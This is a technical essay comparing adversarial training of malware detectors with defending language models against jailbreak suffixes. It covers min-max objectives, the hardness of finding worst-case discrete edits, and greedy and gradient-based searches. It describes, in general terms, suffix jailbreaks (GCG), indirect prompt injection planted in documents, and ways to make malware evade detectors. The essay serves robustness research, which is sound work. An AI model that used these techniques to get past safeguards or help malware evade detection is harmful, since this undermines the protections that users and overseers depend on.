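# Adversarial Training on Discrete Inputs: Malware Detectors as a Precedent for Language Models

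## What do a malware detector and a language model have in common as targets?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. An algorithm alters training inputs so that the model fails on them, and the model then learns to respond to them correctly. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, where an attacker can shift the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice.

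Large language models and many malware detectors take inputs that cannot change by small amounts. The detectors work from a list of yes-or-no facts about a program, and a language model works from a sequence of tokens, the units into which software cuts a text. An attacker therefore has to make discrete edits, switching on a whole feature or replacing a whole token. Malware researchers met this problem first. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used such edits to fool a detector for Android apps. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) expressed the defense as a min-max problem, in which the detector is trained to do as well as possible against the worst edit available. Researchers working on language models have since arrived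 at nearly the same formula.

### Programs as vectors, text as tokens

Windows programs usually come as Portable Executable (PE) files, which contain tables of imports. These are the functions a program uses from the Windows API (application programming interface), such as the one that writes data to disk. Al-Dujaili and colleagues found $m = 22{,}761$ different API calls across 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign PE files. They represented each file as a vector $x \in \{0,1\}^m$, in which each position is 1 if a particular call is present and 0 if it is absent. The vector doesn't record how often or in what order the program makes the calls. A neural network with three hidden layers of 300 units takes the vector and returns one probability for "benign" and one for "malicious".

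Other detectors differ mainly in their list of features. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, used only 160 API calls. Grosse and colleagues used 545,333 features of Android apps, including permissions, components and network addresses. The average app had 48 of these features, so its vector was almost entirely zeros and an attacker had many features to add.

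A language model starts from a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks), each with an index number. In the notation of Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, the vocabulary is $\mathcal V = \{1,\dots,|\mathcal V|\}$ and a prompt is a sequence of such numbers. The model holds a matrix with one column of real numbers per token. Its first step is to swap each index for the matching column, which is the token's embedding. After further layers of arithmetic the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these, one token at a time:

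$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x \oplus y_{1:i-1}),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two sequences and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

Malware detectors and language models both take inputs that can be written as binary vectors. A token can be written as a vector of $|\mathcal V|$ entries with a single 1, and multiplying the embedding matrix by that vector selects the token's column. A prompt is a sequence of these vectors. Their order matters, and each has exactly one 1, whereas a PE file's feature vector can have any number of 1s and the order of its entries has no meaning.

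A researcher can also use gradients to change a token's embedding by a small amount, as with a pixel. However, *MixAT* (2025) notes that the changed embedding generally matches no token, so no user could type it.

### Edits that only add

An attacker wants a malicious program to evade the detector and still work. Hu and Tan give the standard example: removing the "WriteFile" call from a program that writes files may break it. Adding an import that the program never uses doesn't change its behavior. Malware research therefore usually permits only additions, which change 0s to 1s in the program's feature vector but never 1s to 0s. Hu and Tan express this with a logical OR, so the new vector has a 1 wherever the old vector or the list of additions does.

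Grosse and colleagues were stricter. They added only features from the Android manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, because entries there do not interfere with the code. They also stopped at 20 additions, which keeps an app of average size within the usual range. *Tarallo* (2025), which deals with detectors that take whole sequences of API calls, still lets the attacker insert calls but not delete or change them. This insert-only rule is a simplification, and its limits matter in a detailed comparison of the two fields.

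The most studied formal attack on language models is addition-only too. The attacker leaves a harmful request unchanged and appends a fixed-length suffix, often gibberish, chosen to make the model comply. Attackers can also reword the request without crashing anything, and many do. Fu and Wang call the suffix method a token-level attack. They call rewording a prompt-level attack, in which a person or another model rewrites the whole request. The suffix attack is easier to treat mathematically because one can specify exactly which edits the attacker may make, whereas rewording allows whatever the rewriter produces.

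### The min-max objective

Let $D$ be the training examples, each an input $x$ with its correct label or response $y$. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and let $S(x)$ be the allowed set: every version of $x$ that the attacker may submit. Adversarial training then aims at

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

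For each example, the inner maximization looks for the allowed version with the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of these losses. This approach is attractive because if the largest loss in $S(x)$ is small, every attack in $S(x)$ fails, including ones nobody has invented yet. But that guarantee depends on finding the largest loss, and a search that stops at a weaker edit underestimates it.

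Al-Dujaili and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem to justify alternating between finding the worst input and updating the model. With that input held fixed, the gradient is computed as for any ordinary training example and gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The theorem requires the loss to vary smoothly with $\theta$, but $x$ can be discrete. The difficulty with discrete inputs is finding the worst one.

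For malware the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \Big[ \sum_{\text{malicious } x} \; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', 1) \; + \sum_{\text{benign } x} L(\theta, x, 0) \Big],$$

with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. A malicious file that gets a 0.99 probability of being malicious costs about 0.01, and one that gets 0.01 costs about 4.6. Benign files stay as they are, because an honest developer has no reason to make a program look like malware. (Al-Dujaili and colleagues mention an exception, an attacker who plants doctored benign files to spoil the training data, and leave it for later work.) Their training framework, SLEIPNIR, pursues this objective in small batches of files.

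The addition-only rule gives the allowed set

$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in \{0,1\}^m : x \wedge x' = x \,\},$$

where $\wedge$ is a logical AND, entry by entry. In words, every 1 in $x$ is still a 1 in $x'$. With just three features, a file at [1,0,0] has four allowed versions: itself, [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. A file at [0,1,1] has two.

For a language model facing suffixes of $k$ tokens, $S(x) = \{\, x \oplus s : s \in \mathcal V^k \,\}$. An example now consists of a harmful request $x$ and a target $t$, the compliant reply that the attacker hopes to draw out. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used a training loss whose central part fits the general form:

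$$\min_{\theta} \Big[ \sum_{(x,t)} \; \max_{s \in \mathcal V^k} -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x \oplus s)\big) \; + \sum_{(u,v)} -\log p_\theta(v \mid u) \Big].$$

The first sum is large when some suffix makes the target likely. The second is over ordinary questions $u$ with good answers $v$, and has the same role as the benign files in the malware objective. Without such a term, both problems have useless solutions, namely labeling every file malicious and refusing every request.

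Mazeika and colleagues add another term, which rewards the model for giving a fixed refusal when given the same suffix. This term fits the general form less closely, because the search picks the suffix that makes the harmful target most likely, which need not be the one that makes the refusal least likely. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that attacks on language models aim at a particular output, while the textbook objective only pushes the model away from the right one. For a detector with two outputs, these are equivalent, since the probabilities sum to one and lowering "malicious" raises "benign" by the same amount. A language model has countless possible replies, so making the refusal less likely need not make the harmful target more likely.

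### How large the allowed sets are

Under the addition-only rule, an attacker can either add each absent feature or leave it out, so a file with 100 of the 22,761 features has $2^{22{,}661}$ allowed versions. A suffix of $k$ tokens has $|\mathcal V|$ choices at each position, so there are $|\mathcal V|^k$ possible suffixes.

| Input and allowed edits | Number of allowed versions |
|---|---|
| PE file with 100 of 22,761 features, any additions | $2^{22{,}661}$, a number with 6,822 digits |
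| Android app, at most 20 additions from about 234,000 manifest features | about $10^{89}$ |
| Suffix of 20 tokens, vocabulary of 32,000 | about $10^{90}$ |
| Suffix of 120 tokens, same vocabulary | about $4 \times 10^{540}$ |

The uncapped malware set is far larger than either suffix set, mostly because it has no limit on additions. With the limit of 20 additions that Grosse and colleagues imposed, the malware count falls to within a factor of about ten of the count for 20-token suffixes. Both suffix lengths in the table are realistic. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained models on 20-token suffixes and tested them against suffixes of up to 120 tokens.

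Trying every version is infeasible in all four rows. A machine that checked $10^{18}$ suffixes a second would need about $10^{72}$ seconds to try every 20-token suffix, and training would have to repeat the search for every example whenever the parameters changed.

### Stored attacks and fresh ones

The inner maximum depends on $\theta$, so once the model has learned to withstand one edit, the worst edit is probably a different one. Attacks in the training data that were made against an earlier version of the model may therefore no longer be the worst ones.

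One option that takes little compute is to run an attack once, store the results with their correct labels, and train on the enlarged dataset. Grosse and colleagues tested a defense of this kind in 2016, retraining their detector on altered malware. Xhonneux and colleagues class this as data augmentation rather than adversarial training, because the stored examples do not adapt as the model changes. In terms of the formula, they are at best maximizers for the model's earlier parameters.

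Searching for new attacks during training takes a lot of compute. Al-Dujaili and colleagues did this for every batch, generating a new version of each malicious file from the network's current state. This was practical because they used a small feed-forward network. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the suffix search they used, took 20 minutes to produce a single attack on a model with seven billion parameters, so they kept a pool of attacks and improved a few of them at each training step.

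### What counts as a successful attack

Attackers control different parts of the input in different attacks. A malware author supplies the whole file that the detector judges. In a jailbreak, the user of a language model similarly writes the prompt, aiming to get around restrictions on the model's output, typically its refusal to help with something harmful. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, and the user is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, a document or other data that the model will process while working for the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a trusted party's prompt. It attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same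 channel.

The usual measure for detectors is the evasion rate, the share of malicious files that the detector labels benign. This includes files that the detector would miss even without an attack. The undefended detector of Al-Dujaili and colleagues missed 8.1% of unaltered malware, and 41.7% under an attack that changes one feature at a time. Grosse and colleagues excluded malware that the detector had missed before alteration. By their convention, the 41.7% would be about 37%, because the attack added 33.6 percentage points of evasions from the 91.9% of files that the detector had caught. Hu and Tan report the detection rate, which is 100% minus the evasion rate. Comparing results from different malware papers therefore requires converting them to the same measure first.

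For language models the measure is the attack success rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines it for suffixes as the fraction of pairs, each a harmful goal with a suffix, that jailbreak the model. Mazeika and colleagues give a more general version. An attack produces $N$ test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for some harmful behavior $b$, the model $f$ answers each, and a classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if not:

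$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), b\big).$$

Like the evasion rate, the attack success rate includes cases where the model would have failed without any attack. Mazeika and colleagues measure this baseline by testing a "direct request", the harmful question with nothing added, alongside the attacks. The rate is calculated the same way for prompt injections, where success means that the model carried out the planted instruction.

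Attack success is uncertain for different reasons with the two targets. A malware detector's verdict is never in doubt, but the claim that the altered program still does its harm depends on the addition-only rule. A jailbreak prompt is real text that anyone can submit, so the uncertainty is in whether the classifier judges the model's answer correctly. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote would not run, to measure refusal separately from skill. They also found that when success was measured by looking for set phrases in the answer, as in earlier papers, the rate could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model was allowed to generate, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

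## Why is the worst discrete edit so hard to find?

Researchers compute gradients with respect to the input in both fields, although discrete inputs are often said to have none. A malware detector's score is an ordinary formula in $x_1,\dots,x_m$, so it has a slope in each feature even though each feature is only 0 or 1 in a real file. A language model's loss has a slope in each number of a token's embedding. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and the attacker has to jump from 0 to 1 or from one token's embedding to another's.

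Changing a feature from 0 to 1 can have the opposite effect to the one the slope at 0 suggests. Suppose a feature contributes $-x + 4\max(0,\, x - 0.5)$ to a detector's score for "malicious". At $x = 0$ the slope is −1, which suggests that adding the feature would lower the score. But adding it changes $x$ to 1 and raises the contribution from 0 to 1. Neural networks have many bends like the one at $x = 0.5$, because many of their units compute $\max(0, z)$, a function known as the ReLU (rectified linear unit).

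Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, describe the same problem for words. If $C(v)$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the label the attacker wants, and a replacement moves the text's embedding from $v$ to $v'$, the gradient gives the estimate

$$C(v') \approx C(v) + \nabla C(v) \cdot (v' - v).$$

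For a smooth classifier, the error of the gradient estimate grows with the square of the distance between $v$ and $v'$, and even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart. Lei and colleagues tested attacks that could replace up to 20% of the words in a text. Choosing replacements by the gradient alone fooled a convolutional classifier on 12.8% of news articles, 3.4% of emails and 9.1% of Yelp reviews. Trying replacements one word at a time and keeping the best raised these figures to 28.4%, 24.9% and 45.0%, but took about seven times as long.

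A common compromise is to use the gradient only to make a shortlist. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), for example, the search runs the model on each shortlisted token and keeps the original token if no replacement increases the loss.

### Two features that matter only together

Trying out each edit does not solve the problem either. Take a detector with three features that computes

$$s = 2 - 3\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.2\,x_3$$

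and flags a file when $s$ is above 0. The attacker starts from (0,0,0) and wants to lower the score, which is the same as raising the detector's loss.

| Features present | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone | 2 | Flagged |
| $x_3$, with at most one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.8 | Flagged |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | −1 | Evades |
| All three | −1.2 | Evades |

At (0,0,0) the slope is −0.2 in $x_3$ and zero in the other two features, so the gradient points only to $x_3$. Testing each addition separately gives the same result, since adding $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone doesn't change the score. A greedy search repeatedly makes the single edit that lowers the score most, until none lowers it, so it adds $x_3$ and stops at a score of 1.8. The file is still flagged, although adding both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have lowered the score to −1.

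A search that tested pairs of edits would find the answer here, but in a realistic problem it would take a lot of computation. A PE file with 100 of 22,761 features allows 22,661 single additions but about 257 million pairs. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token and 195 billion ways to change two. The detector could just as well depend on three or ten features at once.

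Starting greedy search from a random allowed version takes less computation. Of the eight versions in the example, two already have both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Four have exactly one of them, and greedy search will add the other because doing so lowers the score by 3. The search fails only from (0,0,0) and (0,0,1), so one random start succeeds with probability 3/4, and at least one of three succeeds with probability 63/64. The search has to compute the score after each possible edit instead of relying on the gradient. At (1,0,0) the ReLU is exactly at its corner, where software usually reports a slope of zero, so the gradient would miss $x_2$.

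Random starts help less as more features have to act together. If evasion needs $k$ particular features, and a random start includes each with probability 1/2, the chance of having at least $k-1$ of them is $(k+1)/2^k$. That is about 1% for ten features and 0.002% for twenty. A cap on additions also makes random starts less useful. Suppose the attacker may add only 20 of the 22,661 absent features and picks 19 at random, leaving one for the search. The chance that those 19 include either member of a particular pair is about 1 in 600. Al-Dujaili and colleagues defined their searches to allow starting from any version in $S(x)$, but in their experiments they always started from the unaltered file. One of their methods does introduce randomness at a later stage.

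Words can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose a classifier detects whether a sentence is about death, and its input is "He tipped the pail." Changing the verb to "kicked" leaves a sentence about a pail, and so does changing the noun to "bucket". Making both changes gives an idiom for dying. A search that tests one replacement at a time can miss this pair, because neither replacement alone brings the sentence closer to being about death.

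### Why no fast method is known for every case

The worst discrete edit is hard to find because the effects of edits depend on one another. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) attributes the difficulty of verifying text models to the number of possible synonym swaps, but a large number of options isn't enough to make a problem hard. If every feature added a fixed amount to the score, the attacker could immediately find the best of $2^{22{,}661}$ versions by adding each feature whose amount was negative. Lei and colleagues prove the equivalent for text. If the gradient estimate were exact, each word would have a separate effect, and the best $m$ replacements would be those with the $m$ largest effects.

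ReLU networks can express very complicated dependencies of this kind. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_4$ or not $x_7$". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast method for solving every instance would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

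Katz and colleagues turn each clause into a ReLU unit. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the clause's three conditions, each equal to 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, the network computes

$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big),$$

which is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. (The expression $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ in the three-feature detector is a logical AND built in a similar way.) With $n$ clauses, the sum of the outputs reaches $n$ only if every clause is satisfied. Now imagine a detector that flags a file whenever $n - \tfrac12 - \sum_i y_i$ is above 0. A file evades it only by solving the puzzle. The addition-only rule doesn't make this easier, because a file that starts with none of the relevant features can reach every combination of them.

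For text, Lei and colleagues use the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. In their construction, each word adds a number to a total, replacing the word removes that number, and the attacker wants the total as close as possible to the target. (The formula in their appendix maximizes the distance, but the argument needs it minimized.) An algorithm that always found the best edit would therefore solve subset sum, which is also NP-complete. Greedy search can fail even on three numbers. With the numbers 5, 5 and 7 and a target of 7, the total starts at 17, and replacing both 5s would reach the target. But greedy search replaces the 7 first, because that brings the total to 10, while replacing a 5 brings it only to 12. From 10, it can reach only 5 and 0.

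These results concern the hardest cases, and real detectors aren't designed to encode logic puzzles. An exact solver may have to consider each ReLU both switched on and switched off, which for 300 units means up to $2^{300}$ combinations. But *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that the Reluplex solver often doesn't need to split a unit into these two cases. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports verifying properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. That is a third as many units as in the detector that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained, and far fewer than in a language model. So the hardness results rule out a fast method that works for all networks (unless every NP-complete problem has one), but they don't prove that the worst edit is impractical to find for any particular detector.

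### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search is reliable when edits have diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ be the most that an attacker can gain by making some or all of the edits in a set $S$. The function $f$ is submodular if, whenever $X$ is a subset of $Y$ and $e$ is an edit outside $Y$,

$$f(X \cup \{e\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{e\}) - f(Y).$$

This means an edit adds at least as much gain when made early as when made after other edits. The gain also never falls when $S$ grows, because the attacker can leave the extra edits unused. Under these two conditions, greedy search limited to $m$ edits achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best gain possible within that limit.

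The proof compares greedy search with the best set of $m$ edits, whose gain is $G$. At any stage, adding every edit in the best set would close the remaining gap to $G$. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from those $m$ edits add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes $1/m$ of it or more. Greedy search chooses an edit at least that good, so each step leaves at most $1 - 1/m$ of the gap. After $m$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/m)^m\, G$ remains, which is less than $G/e$.

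In the three-feature example, adding $x_1$ gains nothing at first but gains 3 once $x_2$ is present, so returns increase. With a limit of two edits, greedy search gains 0.2 and the best pair gains 3. Replacing the 3 in the formula with a larger number can make the ratio arbitrarily bad. Even if the guarantee did hold, the attack might still fail. From a starting score of 2, a guaranteed 63% of the best gain of 3 would only lower the score to about 0.1, and the detector would still flag the file. When it holds, the guarantee could be more useful to a defender, because if greedy search gains $g$, no permitted set of edits gains more than about $1.6g$.

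Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of text classifier, under narrow conditions:

- A convolutional network that reads text in windows which don't overlap, has no negative weights in its output layer, and faces only replacements that never lower the response of any of its filters. The theorem also leaves out dropout (random noise from switching units off) and the final step that turns scores into probabilities.
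- A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, whose memory is a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave. The ReLU is convex, so it doesn't qualify.

The proof for convolutional networks covers windows of one word and extends to longer windows by treating each window as a unit. An attacker who edits words separately may still find two words in the same window that have an effect only when both are changed, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$. The networks that Lei and colleagues attacked also don't fit the theorems well. One had a memory of 512 units, and the other ran with dropout switched on.

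The most effective word-level attack by Lei and colleagues used the gradient to pick up to five words at a time, then tried combinations of replacements for them. With the same 20% limit, it fooled the convolutional classifier on 45.4% of news articles, 45.3% of emails and 55.9% of reviews, much more often than changing one word at a time did. Some of that improvement may have come from finding replacements that were more effective together. Lei and colleagues also suggest that the effect of replacing a single word was hard to tell apart from the dropout noise.

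### Training on the edit that the search found

Write the worst-case loss for one example, the inner maximum, as

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Danskin's theorem, the 1960s result that justifies alternating between search and update, gives the slope of $\phi$ with respect to the parameters $\theta$. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it for any compact $S(x)$, which covers every finite set, and any $L$ whose gradient in $\theta$ varies continuously. The rate at which $\phi$ changes when the parameters move in a direction $h$ is then

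$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{x' \in S^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x', y),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every version of the input that attains the maximum. If there is only one, the slope of $\phi$ is just the slope of $L$ with that version held fixed. (ReLU networks have corners where the gradient jumps. Madry and colleagues assume that training never lands exactly on one.)

If several versions tie, the formula takes the maximum over all of them, so a change to the parameters helps only if it lowers the loss on every one. Suppose two edits of the same file, A and B, have losses

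$$L_A = 1 + \theta_1 + 2\theta_2, \qquad L_B = 1 + \theta_1 - 2\theta_2,$$

and training stands at $\theta = (0,0)$, where both equal 1. The gradient for A is (1, 2). A step of 0.1 against it leads to (−0.1, −0.2), where $L_A$ has fallen to 0.5 but $L_B$ has risen to 1.3. The worst case is now worse. A step of 0.1 against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), would have lowered both losses to 0.9.

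Madry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximizer reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false and that the step can increase the loss, however small it is. In a trained network, two discrete edits would tie exactly only by coincidence, but a near tie causes the same problem at realistic step sizes. For example, if $L_B$ had started at 0.95, the step above would have raised it to 1.25.

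Adversarial training can still recover from this bad step if the search finds the worst edit, which is now B. A step of 0.1 against B's gradient then leads to (−0.2, 0), where both losses are 0.8. If the search misses B and returns A again, the parameters move to (−0.2, −0.4). Training then appears to have succeeded because the loss on A is 0, but the true worst-case loss has risen to 1.6.

As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues propose finding several bad versions of each input and combining their gradients into the direction that reduces the worst-case loss fastest. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, their method made some networks robust faster early in training. Ordinary adversarial training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, a common way of rescaling values between layers, and the researchers could not explain why. So it is unclear how much damage ties do in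 practice.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tried the remedy on text classifiers. Finding several strong word-level attacks per example was too slow, so the search ran in the embedding space from several starting points. The resulting models seemed robust, but the paper attributes this to overconfidence. On movie reviews, one model's average confidence in its chosen label was 99.97% for ordinary text and 99.91% for text altered by an attack. Without the method's gradient rescaling, the averages were 97% and 86%. Ordinary training with the same rescaling also produced extreme confidence. When confidence is close to 100%, trying out a word changes it very little, which probably gives a search little information about which words to choose. A model can then seem robust only because the search failed.

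An approximate maximizer weakens the theorem's guarantee even when there are no ties. Madry and colleagues argue that an edit that is the worst only in its neighborhood is still the worst in some smaller set $S'$, and that the theorem applies to $S'$. This is correct, but the theorem then guarantees progress only against an attacker confined to $S'$. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" to such searches, but reports that training works well in practice, at least against the type of change used in training.

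*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a wrong maximizer can also give a gradient of zero, so that training stalls. The three-feature detector has a version of this problem. Suppose training can adjust the weights 3 and 0.2, and the search returns (0,0,1). At that point $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is zero, so the gradient for the weight 3 is zero as well. Training reduces the weight on $x_3$ and leaves the other alone. When the weight on $x_3$ has shrunk to nothing, the search can't lower the score at all, and adding $x_1$ and $x_2$ still brings it to −1. (Training could also raise the constant 2, but the benign files hold it down.)

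### Which difficulties continuous inputs share

Ties and imperfect searches affect image classifiers too. The theorem and its limits are the same for pixels, and Latorre and colleagues ran their experiments on images. Katz and colleagues also extend their hardness result to inputs that may take any value from 0 to 1, by adding units meant to force each input close to one end of the range. Their printed expression does not exclude values in the middle, but the idea works with $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

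Continuous inputs can have flat regions too. In the three-feature example, an attacker who could set features to 0.1 or 0.3 would still find no slope in $x_1$ or $x_2$ near (0,0,0). Image attackers are less likely to get stuck this way because they usually make very small changes, and over a short distance the slope at the start is often a fair guide. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* reports that searches on the same image from different starting points end at different perturbations with similar losses, all far above the loss on the unaltered image. If that holds generally, an image classifier's defender loses little by missing the worst perturbation. In the three-feature example, by contrast, one search ends at a score of 1.8 and another at −1.2.

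Discrete inputs are also harder to search because an attacker can't submit the points between them. With an image, a small enough step along a nonzero gradient raises the loss, and the result is still an image the attacker could submit, within the limits on pixel values. A search that moves smoothly between 0 and 1 has to round its answer, which can undo the gain. In the three-feature example, (0.9, 0.4, 0) scores 1.1 but rounds to (1, 0, 0), which scores 2. The method that Fu and Wang analyze avoids rounding by searching a language model's embedding space and training directly on the result. The search can take small steps within a fixed distance of each token's embedding, but it can still stop short of the maximum, and the model trains on vectors that no attacker could type.

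## Which search shortcuts stand in for the worst edit?

Researchers in both fields usually can't find the worst edit, so they use search heuristics instead. Most of these use the gradient to pick candidate edits, and they work in much the same way for malware features as for tokens. But a full search for one token suffix takes roughly a hundred million times as much computation as a search for one altered malware file.

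### The SLEIPNIR training loop

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained their malware detector by repeating four steps:

1. Take a batch of 16 files, some malicious and some benign.
2. For each malicious file $x$, search $S(x)$ for a version with a high loss under the network's current parameters.
3. Replace the malicious files with these versions and leave the benign files alone.
4. Adjust the parameters once to reduce the loss on the new batch.

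They made 150 passes through the training set and kept the parameters with the lowest loss on separate validation files. Step 2 works with any search method, and they compared four, each taking 50 gradient steps per file.

Two of the searches use a continuous relaxation. Each feature may take any value from 0 to 1, and every step moves it by 0.02 in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_j^{t+1} = \min\Big(1,\; \max\Big(0,\; x_j^t + 0.02\,\operatorname{sgn}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j^t}\Big)\Big).$$

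The function sgn is 1 for a positive slope, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a flat one, so steep and gentle slopes count the same. This search is a multi-step form of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack on image classifiers. Fifty steps of 0.02 add up to 1, just enough to change a feature from absent (0) to present (1).

The result can contain fractions, but a real file's features are all 0 or 1, so the search has to round it. The deterministic version, dFGSM, sets a feature to 1 if its value is above a fixed threshold. (Hu and Tan's earlier attack used a threshold of 0.5.) The randomized version, rFGSM, draws a separate threshold for each feature, uniformly between 0 and 1, so a feature at 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3. Both versions then restore all of the file's original features with a logical OR, compare the rounded file with the unaltered one, and keep whichever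 has the higher loss.

The two kinds of rounding can differ only for features that end up between 0 and 1. A feature whose slope is positive at every step reaches 1, and both searches add it. The earlier example feature, which contributes $-x + 4\max(0,\, x - 0.5)$ to the score for "malicious", climbs to 0.5, where the slope changes sign. It then alternates between 0.50 and 0.52, and is at 0.52 after 50 steps. With a threshold of 0.5, dFGSM always adds this feature, mistakenly raising the score by 1. rFGSM leaves it out 48% of the time. The final comparison with the unaltered file prevents the mistake if this is the only change, but not if other additions lower the score by more than 1.

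### Switching features directly

The other two searches use only 0-or-1 vectors. They compute the gradient at one of these vectors, switch one or more features, and repeat. They then return the vector with the highest loss among those they visited.

Bit gradient ascent (BGA) switches every feature for which

$$(1 - 2x_j^t)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j^t} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\big\lVert \nabla_x L \big\rVert_2 .$$

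The factor $1 - 2x_j^t$ is 1 for an absent feature and −1 for a present one, so the left side estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature were switched. The right side is the root mean square of all $m$ slopes, so BGA switches every feature whose estimated gain is at least as large as a typical slope. BGA can remove features it added earlier, but a logical OR again protects the original file's features.

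At each step, bit coordinate ascent (BCA) switches only the feature with the highest estimated gain, so it can add at most 50 features in 50 steps, whereas the other three searches can add thousands.

A file evades the three-feature detector from earlier only by having both $x_1$ and $x_2$, while $x_3$ lowers the score slightly on its own. At (0,0,0), the score has a nonzero slope only in $x_3$, so dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA all end at (0,0,1), which the detector still flags. The random rounding in rFGSM makes no difference, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ never move away from 0.

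BCA also starts by adding $x_3$, but it has to switch a feature at every step. Undoing $x_3$ has a negative estimated gain, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ have estimated gains of zero, so it switches one of those two. If the software breaks ties at random, BCA soon has both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the file evades detection. If the software always takes the first feature in a tie, BCA switches $x_1$ on and off forever. With thousands of features with zero estimated gain, BCA would rarely find the right pair by breaking ties at random.

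BCA can also get stuck, at least as Al-Dujaili and colleagues define it. If the highest estimated gain comes from removing one of the file's original features, BCA switches that feature off and the OR switches it back on. The file is then unchanged, so the next step picks the same feature again. Choosing only among features that the original file lacks would prevent this.

### Raising the benign output

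Grosse and colleagues had published a search similar to BCA in 2016. It computes the slope of $F_0$, the detector's probability that an app is benign, with respect to each feature absent from the app's Android manifest. It adds the feature with the steepest upward slope and repeats until the detector labels the app benign, it has made 20 additions, or no slope is positive. The search fooled detectors on 35% to 84% of the malware they had previously caught, depending on the size of the network and the share of malware in its training batches. The average number of additions ranged from 10.5 to 17.8.

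Al-Dujaili and colleagues stress that this search raises the benign output instead of the loss, and say that it is indifferent to the malicious output. If the outputs are probabilities, this makes no difference to which feature the search picks. The malicious probability is $F_1 = 1 - F_0$ and the loss is $L = -\log F_1$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{F_1}\,\frac{\partial F_0}{\partial x_j}.$$

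The factor $1/F_1$ is the same for every feature, so ranking the features by either slope gives the same order. The orders can differ only if the search uses the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities, because a feature can raise the benign score while raising the malicious score even more.

The stopping rule probably matters more for training. A search that stops as soon as the detector labels the file benign may return a file with a malicious probability just below 0.5, which has a loss of about 0.7. Continuing might have found a version with a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6, and the min-max objective requires the highest loss. On the other hand, the search by Grosse and colleagues considers only absent features, so it can't get stuck as BCA can. That may partly explain why it evaded the undefended detector of Al-Dujaili and colleagues far more often than BCA did.

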